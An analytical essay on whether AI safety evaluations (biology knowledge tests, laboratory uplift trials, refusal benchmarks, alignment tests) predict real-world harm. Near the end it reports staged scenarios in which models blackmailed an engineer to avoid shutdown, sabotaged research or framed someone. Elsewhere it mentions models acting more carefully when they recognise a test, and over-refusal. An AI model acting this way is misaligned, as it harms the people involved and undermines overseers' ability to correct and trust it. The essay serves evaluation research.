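Evaluators give AI models written biology exams because someone might use a model to make a biological weapon. A model that passes may still give an attacker little practical help, because an attack requires several steps beyond getting a correct answer.

| Step toward harm | How researchers measure it | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
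| The model answers biology questions correctly | Written tests | Plentiful |
| A person produces better answers or plans with the model than without it | Uplift trials on paper or at a computer | Several trials, mostly small |
| A novice completes more laboratory work with the model than without it | Uplift trials in a laboratory | A trial with 153 people, and a few small or short pilots |
| Someone who intends harm succeeds because of the model | No direct measurement | None |

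Only the last row is the outcome, the equivalent of losing sight. Everything above it is a proxy metric.

### Written tests

An early public test was WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, resembles it or forms one part of it. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Two open models of the time, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored 65.5% and 76.3% on the biology questions.

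Li and colleagues thought a low score was more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

They also checked whether the public biology questions were a good proxy for 122 others they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. After they trained the models to forget the hazardous material, scores on the public questions fell to 29.3% and 30.9%, and scores on the withheld questions fell to similar levels.

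So the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones. But both sets are multiple-choice, and the check covered only two models. The check also doesn't show that lowering a model's score makes anyone less able to do harm. Researchers still use WMDP to compare methods of making models forget, as in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which describes a version with about 1,270 biology questions.

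The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, is harder and more practical. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and some questions include images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and no others. Experts averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to anything except language models and colleagues. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model in the original study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialties.

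Scores have risen since. Anthropic reports 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it introduced in April 2026. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 52% and tied for third among 13 models. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Beam answered only the questions without images, while Anthropic gave its models search tools and reported the best result from several versions.

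The marking scheme also makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it may be, because one wrong judgment costs the whole question. Suppose every question had five statements, and a test-taker judged each one correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then:

score = p⁵

experts: p = 0.221^(1/5) ≈ 0.74

Claude Mythos Preview: p = 0.574^(1/5) ≈ 0.90

On these assumptions, a score 2.6 times as high means judging 90% of statements correctly instead of 74%. That is still a big improvement, but it doesn't make the model 2.6 times as useful.

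### Novices with a model, on paper

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people with little biology experience did better with models than with the internet alone. Ten people without a science background took the written tests over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people, who could program, typically each did one longer computer task under one condition. The models dated from mid-2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

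On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, the latter slightly above the experts' score. On a second virology test, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly 3.5 times as high.

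The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. A model's score alone therefore doesn't show how well a person will do with it, even when the person only has to answer questions.

On one long virology task, access to models made no clear difference. Participants scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. The comparison on the written tests also included only ten people, though each answered many questions.

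*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* compares earlier trials by an uplift ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. In one early study, 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper, and the ratio was 0.94. In an OpenAI study, 100 people were given research tasks, and the ratio was 1.15. Neither result was statistically significant. Anthropic's trials, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a weapon, produced ratios of up to 2.5.

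The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people per group. Trials this small give imprecise estimates. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 in one of Anthropic's trials and a non-significant 1.5 in another.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices do the work by hand in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

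The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a poor result. The internet-only group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but software blocked their access to language models. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

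The five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, and completing all three was the main outcome. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

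| Task | Completed with models | Completed with internet only | Risk ratio (95% CI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
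| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

(The percentages for pipetting, DNA, virus and RNA follow from the published differences and ratios.)

Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells, with a one-tailed P value of .059. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in that task was larger (79.7% against 62.5%, P = .025). But this analysis excludes people who dropped out, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

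Other secondary results also favored the models. People who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the model group reached 21 of them at a higher rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind would be 1.42 times as high with models (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is suggestive at best.

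### Strong scores, little practical help

On one reading, the trial shows that written tests overstate how much models help in practice. The researchers had picked the models partly for their performance on biology tests, including the VCT. If that performance translated into help for novices in a laboratory, the model group should have done much better.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of people without them. Both figures were far too high, so the forecasters misjudged both how hard the laboratory work was and how much the models would help.

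The written trial by Zhang and colleagues makes a useful comparison because it also gave mid-2025 models to novices. Risk ratios would be misleading here. If 55% of people succeed without a model, no model can raise the rate more than 1.8-fold. Odds ratios don't have that ceiling. For growing cells, the laboratory figures give:

odds ratio = (53/24) / (42/34) ≈ 1.8

That is the highest figure among the five tasks, and the lowest is about 0.8. The odds ratio in the written trial was 4.16. The participants and tasks differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the advantage on written tasks disappears in the laboratory.

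There are several plausible reasons. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Handling cells without contaminating them is also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the other group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

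Some of the problem lay in the models' answers. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A high VCT score evidently didn't guarantee that a model could give reliable advice on that task.

### What 153 people can't exclude

Alternatively, the trial may have been too small to find a real benefit. Only nine people completed the core sequence, and moving two or three of them from one group to the other would have changed the result considerably. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

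Doubling the odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. For a 90% chance of detecting that with the same one-tailed test, a trial would need roughly:

people per group ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.123 × 0.877) / 0.057² ≈ 450

That is 900 people in all, for eight weeks each. Most organizations couldn't run such a trial for every new model.

A non-significant difference therefore isn't evidence of safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers decide in advance on the smallest uplift that would worry them, such as a ratio of 5, then test whether the data exclude it. The laboratory trial meets that standard, because the interval for the core sequence has an upper bound of 2.62. But a fivefold increase would have meant a third of novices finishing, so 5 is a lenient limit, and the trial would not meet a limit of 2.

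The models are also out of date. Participants had Claude Opus 4 for most of the trial and GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that hindered people in assembling DNA. Users may also have become better at getting help from models. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. People who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, but the interval for that association ran from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage.

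Finally, results from novices may not apply to trained biologists, who can recognize a bad suggestion and ask a better question. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The VCT may well be a better guide to how much a model helps such people, since experts wrote it in their own terms, but a trial with undergraduates can't test this.

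Both readings are partly right. The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a model with expert-level test scores didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence that models didn't help them at all. The secondary results suggest that the models helped somewhat.

One trial also can't establish how practical help rises with test scores. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes fitting an equation to results from many models:

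uplift = β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

Developers could then estimate uplift for a new model from its scores and run human trials only as spot checks. This closely resembles the trial-level regression for surrogate endpoints, and with enough data it could yield something like a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest rise in score that reliably predicts more practical help. Participants in the laboratory trial switched freely between models of the same generation, so their results provide only about one data point for such a regression.

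### Scores, trials and risk thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and "CB-2" if it could do so for novel ones. The company sets a level for each test at which it considers the result notable. Anthropic gives these results for Claude Mythos Preview:

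| Measure | Notable level | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VCT score | 22.1%, the expert average | 57.4% |
| Scores on two long virology tasks | Above 80% | 81% and 94% |
| Experts' median rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical errors in protocols that biologists wrote with the model | Fewer than 1.8 out of 18 | 4.3 |

The model reached the notable level on every measure except a trial that scored protocols people wrote with its help. In that trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked 18 points where an error would make the whole procedure fail.

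The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, significantly better than a control group of six with only the internet. Ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. An earlier group with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so protocols weren't always better with a newer model, though that group had four days to use its 16 hours and the others had three. Nobody produced a protocol without critical errors. When the model worked alone as an agent, it averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists added little.

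In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. They noted that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea instead of challenging it, a weakness that a multiple-choice test would be unlikely to reveal.

Two months later, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic considered the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to would-be weapon makers, and again said it was uncertain.

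It can be reasonable to treat a model as dangerous based on written tests and expert opinion, even if those measures aren't validated. If the judgment is wrong, the main harm is unnecessary safeguards. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model in two forms, and the form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, won't perform certain high-risk biology tasks. That inconveniences some legitimate researchers, but releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could be far worse. Using a test to show that a model is safe requires stronger evidence.

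A threshold also stops being informative once every new model passes it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice the expert average on the VCT, so a higher score from a later model couldn't trigger any further warning. Writing about Opus 4.6, thezvi argued that if a model aces every test for a property, the company should either presume that the model has the property or find better tests. The laboratory trial is a reason to prefer better tests, because models that scored high on knowledge tests gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. Until such tests exist, it is safer to presume that a model has the dangerous ability, even though it may not.

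Anthropic seems to be relying less on fixed cut-offs. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a policy adopted in February 2026 that puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. This lets the company take a trial's weaknesses into account, but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

### Laboratory work as an intermediate measure

Completing laboratory tasks is closer to the harm than answering questions is, just as macular edema is closer to blindness than a microaneurysm is, but it is still an intermediate measure. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, used harmless organisms, and split the work into separate tasks that participants never had to combine. Someone trying to build a weapon would have to obtain everything, make the whole process work, and avoid getting caught. If those obstacles stopped every attempt,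 a model could double the number of novices who complete the laboratory tasks without enabling a single attack.

A laboratory trial can also miss help that a model gives outside the laboratory. The participants had clear goals and a place to work, so the trial couldn't measure whether a model helps people choose a feasible plan, find collaborators or solve supply problems. Ruboxistaurin may have protected sight in a way that the severity scale didn't record, and a model could similarly make an attack more likely without changing how many people complete a laboratory task.

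The participants were also paid volunteers who meant no harm, and they stopped after eight weeks. A real attacker might keep trying for years, or might give up sooner without a salary and a well-stocked laboratory. No ethical experiment can recruit people who intend mass harm and count how many succeed, and real attempts are too rare to tell with ordinary statistics whether a particular model has made them more likely.

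## Refusal rates on harmful prompts

A refusal benchmark tests whether a model will share the kind of dangerous knowledge that a biology exam tests for. Researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and report how many it refuses. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm people will do with its help, and a refusal rate measures that only indirectly.

### How a refusal benchmark works

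A refusal benchmark gives a model prompts it should turn down, such as requests for help with fraud or a violent attack. A grader, usually another language model, labels each reply as safe or harmful. Some researchers then report the share of prompts the model refused, while others report the share that produced a harmful reply, often called the attack success rate.

*SafeStart* (2026) used this method to test whether a cheaper way of running certain models makes them less safe. The researchers sent each model 472 harmful requests and used a classifier to label the replies. They checked the results with a second classifier, and two people labeled 587 replies without knowing which version of the model had written them. The two people agreed on 97.3% of these replies, so the labels seem clear enough for humans to apply consistently.

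The researchers also reran the original models with the prompts in a different order. The share of harmful replies changed by up to 2.75 percentage points, or about 13 prompts out of 472, because the computations aren't exactly reproducible. A difference of one or two points between models may therefore be noise.

A refusal can come from the model or from a filter that the provider runs around it, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts the two separately. The combined rate matters for people using a company's app, but only the model's own refusals count when someone downloads the model and runs it without the filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* also found that refusals were inconsistent from one run to the next.

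A developer can raise a model's refusal rate just by making it more cautious about everything, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore also test for over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models and found that those with better refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

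Refusal tests can also become too easy. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, its recent models scored almost perfectly on the company's standard test, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI replaced it with a harder set that resembles real conversations and includes several rounds of messages.

### From a refused prompt to a harm prevented

The share of test prompts a model refuses is different from the rate at which it gives harmful answers in use, and both are different from the harm that follows. Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to get from the first quantity to the second:

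harmful answers per message = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages that make such requests

They applied this to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from one benchmark and a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million messages | Unrefused requests per million messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
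| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

(The last column follows from the formula. Yu and colleagues print different figures for the last two rows, which don't match it.)

The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but it would have answered about six times as many sexual requests because they are much more common. This estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests at the same rate as test prompts and that every request it doesn't refuse gets a harmful answer, and either assumption could be wrong.

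The third quantity depends on what people do with the answers. Thousands of sexual stories might harm nobody, while one bad reply about self-harm could contribute to a death. Someone who is refused may also rephrase the request, try another model or search the internet. In that case the refusal prevents little harm, which is why researchers run uplift trials.

Yu and colleagues illustrate how many other numbers an estimate of consequences needs. They start with the 0.6% failure rate of GPT-4 Turbo on copyright prompts and estimate a medium-sized platform's yearly legal liability. They assume that 1% of 3.6 million messages are relevant, that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, and that average damages are $31,591:

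0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $13,600

Only the first number comes from a safety benchmark. The others are rough estimates, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten.

A medical trial shows how much language models' performance can differ between a test and actual use, although it measured helpful answers rather than refusals. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reanalyzed the trial, in which the models identified 95% of medical conditions from complete descriptions written by doctors. When members of the public used the models, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without them.

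| What changed | Correct | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' descriptions, one message | 95% | — |
| Patients' descriptions, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' descriptions, several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| Real users make the final judgment | 34% | 30 points |

More realistic test conversations could reveal the first two drops. The last drop depends on what people do with a model's advice, so Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure it without data on human behavior. This was one trial, and the size of each drop depends partly on the order of the steps. With harmful requests, the same human errors could protect the public, because someone who gets a dangerous answer may fail to use it.

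### What the benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that researchers already expect, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behavior. A model could refuse every prompt in a fixed set and still cause harm of a kind the set doesn't cover.

The 79% of benchmarks that rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail rates may count a rude joke and a workable plan for violence as one failure each. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, only 14 give a principled reason for their scale.

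Yu and colleagues argue that each proxy step, from the idea of safety to a set of prompts and from the prompts to a score, makes the score a weaker guide to real harm. Only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they don't cover, so a reader of the score often can't tell which risks it leaves out.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use "construct" for something abstract that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence, and safety is also a construct in this sense. They stress that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. For example, a refusal rate may be good evidence that a model turns down direct requests for help with fraud but poor evidence that the model is safe.

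Measuring the right concept does not make a benchmark a valid surrogate endpoint. A refusal benchmark could perfectly measure a model's tendency to refuse and still fail to predict harm. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that even the more basic task of measuring the right concept needs better practices.

Researchers can check construct validity by comparing how different tests rank the same models. Tests of the same concept should produce similar rankings, and tests of different concepts should produce less similar ones. Desai and colleagues did this for 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable for the main analysis. Refusal benchmarks often ranked models differently, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero.

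In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests in which a language model graded free-form answers.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. A model might refuse harmful prompts about weapons more often than those about fraud, so two good tests with different prompts could rank it differently. In that case, the "refusal rate" a company reports depends on the test, and readers need to know which test produced it.

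### Safetywashing and the 2026 audit

An earlier worry was that safety scores simply measured how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting general improvements in ability as progress on safety. The paper combined 12 ability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely safety scores correlated with this score.

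About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge and 0.81 for one on common misconceptions. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by training a bigger model, then advertise the result.

By contrast, scores on tests of whether models resist attempts to get around their refusals had correlations with ability of −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models did slightly worse, if anything. This suggests that the tests don't mainly measure ability, but Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good.

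In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for other faults in four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They ran the official tests on up to 22 models and asked whether a developer could use one score in place of another.

One of the four, R-Judge, shows a model records of an agent's actions and asks whether they are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches them all, and is right 52.7% of the time:

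F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.690

That beat five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. R-Judge tests judgment, not refusal, but it has the same flaw as a refusal benchmark on which a model can get a top score by refusing everything. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, would give the program only 0.5, the same as guessing.

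AgentHarm, another of the four, is closer to a refusal test. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores the same as one that refuses. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. It also scored only 30% on a hard science exam, so it may have lacked the skill to finish some tasks. If so, a more capable model that complied with harmful requests equally often would be more dangerous.

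The same model had the worst score for recognizing harmless records on R-Judge, and one of the worst on a test of whether agents obey instructions planted in the material they read. The benchmarks measure different behavior, so their rankings needn't agree. But a developer who picks a model by its "safety score" on one benchmark could easily have picked a different model by using another.

Another result from the audit supports refusal tests. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of harmful compliance (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97, 19 models). The two tests use different prompts and methods, so willingness to comply seems to be a real and fairly consistent trait. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in staged scenarios was only 0.13, although with so few models the audit could have missed a moderate relationship.

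Ren and colleagues showed that a safety score may actually measure ability. According to the audit, a model can also get a high safety score by following a useless strategy or by being incompetent.

### Zero harmful answers in 520 prompts

Even a valid test has trouble with rare events. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what it means if a model gives no harmful answers to any of them. If each prompt independently has a chance p of drawing a harmful answer, then:

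chance of a clean sheet = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000:

(1 − 0.001)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.59

Such a model would have no failures 59% of the time. The chance that a model with no failures is that harmful is a different number, because it also depends on how likely that rate was before the test.

A clean sheet does set an upper limit on the rate. The limit is the rate at which a clean sheet would happen only 5% of the time:

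1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057, or 0.57%

The "rule of three" in medical statistics puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n when nothing goes wrong in n cases. Here, the model could still give a harmful answer to as many as 1 in 174 requests of the same kind.

To see how much a clean sheet should change someone's mind, Kaur compares two possible models, one with a higher harm rate p₁ and one with a lower rate p₀:

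likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds before the test that the model has the higher rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no information, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. The table assumes that both rates seemed equally likely before the test.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Remaining chance of the higher rate |
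| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 49% |

A model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts should give about five in 520, so seeing none would be surprising. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably give none, so the test could not show which of two models with rates that low was safer. Finding no harmful answers is therefore good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones, which may include the most catastrophic.

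One harmful answer in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 20,000. But if the possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail more often. If researchers can reproduce a harmful answer, they have shown that the model can give it, and no number of prompts without a harmful answer can disprove that.

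More prompts do help. Kaur calculates how many a clean sheet would need:

| Aim | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model this harmful passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds of this rate, against half of it, tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every aim in the first column but for none in the other two. Comparing two models is even harder. Researchers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%.

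A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative figures, that a skilled team of testers would find a serious failure in 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed test would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But someone has to measure the team's success on both models known to be unsafe and models known to be acceptable, because a team that breaks both equally often provides no information about which models are safe.

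### Prompts that resemble each other

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, meaning a model's reply to one doesn't help predict its reply to another. But real test sets contain many variations on the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest, so the extra prompts add little information.

AdvBench is a clear case because a language model wrote its prompts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combined it with two other test sets, then removed near-duplicates and a few prompts on an excluded subject, which left 360 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful responses to 360 independent prompts 70% of the time, compared with 59% for 520. The upper limit on the harm rate after such a result would rise from 0.57% to 0.83%.

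Prompts can be related without being near-duplicates. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with a formula that Kaur borrows:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of related ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, they would give about as much information as 153 independent ones. This figure is approximate, but related prompts always make a result with no failures more likely.

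What researchers count also matters. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response that the graders judged too harmful. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. The rate per response would have been more useful because users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate it from the published figures.

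### Test prompts and ordinary use

Kaur also measured how closely test prompts resemble what people type to chatbots, comparing AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users on two standard measures of text similarity. Test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 with each other, but only about 0.06 with the real messages.

That gap is weak evidence of a problem. Recipes would also resemble each other more than they resemble a random sample of conversations, and most people aren't asking for anything harmful. The relevant comparison is with messages from people who want to cause harm. Kaur acknowledges this but knows of no large public collection of such messages, so nobody outside the companies can easily make the comparison.

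The missing comparison matters because a larger sample can't replace it. Let w be the share of real harmful requests that resemble the test prompts. Then:

harm rate in use = w × (rate on requests like the test prompts) + (1 − w) × (rate on other requests)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that w is 0.3 and the model gives harmful answers to 2% of the other requests. After 520 clean prompts, the first part of the sum is at most 0.3 × 0.57%, or about 0.17%. After a million clean prompts, it is practically zero. The second part is 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%, in both cases. Even a million prompts would give the researchers a very precise estimate for only 30% of the requests and no information about the rest.

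Test results can understate or overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI built some of its tests around cases that its models were handling badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A model may do much better in ordinary use than on such tests. It may also do worse in ordinary use if it recognizes a test and behaves more carefully there.

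Companies are in the best position to show whether refusal scores track harmful answers in real use, because they can sample and grade real conversations. OpenAI already draws some test requests from real use. If several companies published both measures, researchers could check whether models with better refusal scores also give fewer harmful answers in use. That would resemble the trial-level evidence for a surrogate endpoint, though it still wouldn't measure any harm that results from those answers.

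### When a refusal rate is informative

Despite these limits, a refusal is a more direct safeguard than most markers in this field, because the person making the request doesn't get that answer from the model. A harmful answer is a necessary step in any harm that depends on one, whereas microaneurysms may not be a step toward vision loss.

Refusal tests are also good at finding problems. If a model readily complies with plain requests for help with violence, its developer doesn't need a validated surrogate to know that something is wrong. The developer can also run the same prompts on every new version and catch a sharp drop in refusals before release, as long as the drop is larger than the variation between runs. This resembles using retinal thickness in an early trial, where a later test can correct a mistake.

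For common harms, a test that finds no harmful answers can be reassuring. Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks, because finding no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate, compared with a 0.5% rate, by a factor of almost 14. The claim has to match the evidence, so a company with that result could report that the harm rate is probably below 0.57% on prompts of this kind, instead of saying that it observed no harmful answers.

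Reporting the result this way requires only the number of prompts, the number of failures and some account of how closely the prompts are related. Kaur looked for these in nine public reports on leading models. Only one result, a harm rate, came with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none of the reports gave the information needed to adjust for related prompts.

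## Alignment test scores and conduct outside the tests

Refusal tests measure how a model responds to requests for help with harm, while alignment tests measure what it does when nobody has asked for harm but the situation gives it an incentive to cause harm. Researchers typically give an AI agent a goal, some invented emails or files, and a way to reach the goal by doing something wrong. The score is the share of runs in which the agent takes that route. Developers can lower the score by training the model, but the model may not behave any better outside the test.

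### Training on the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged the model's results across three staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

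| Extra training data | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | — | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More data of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

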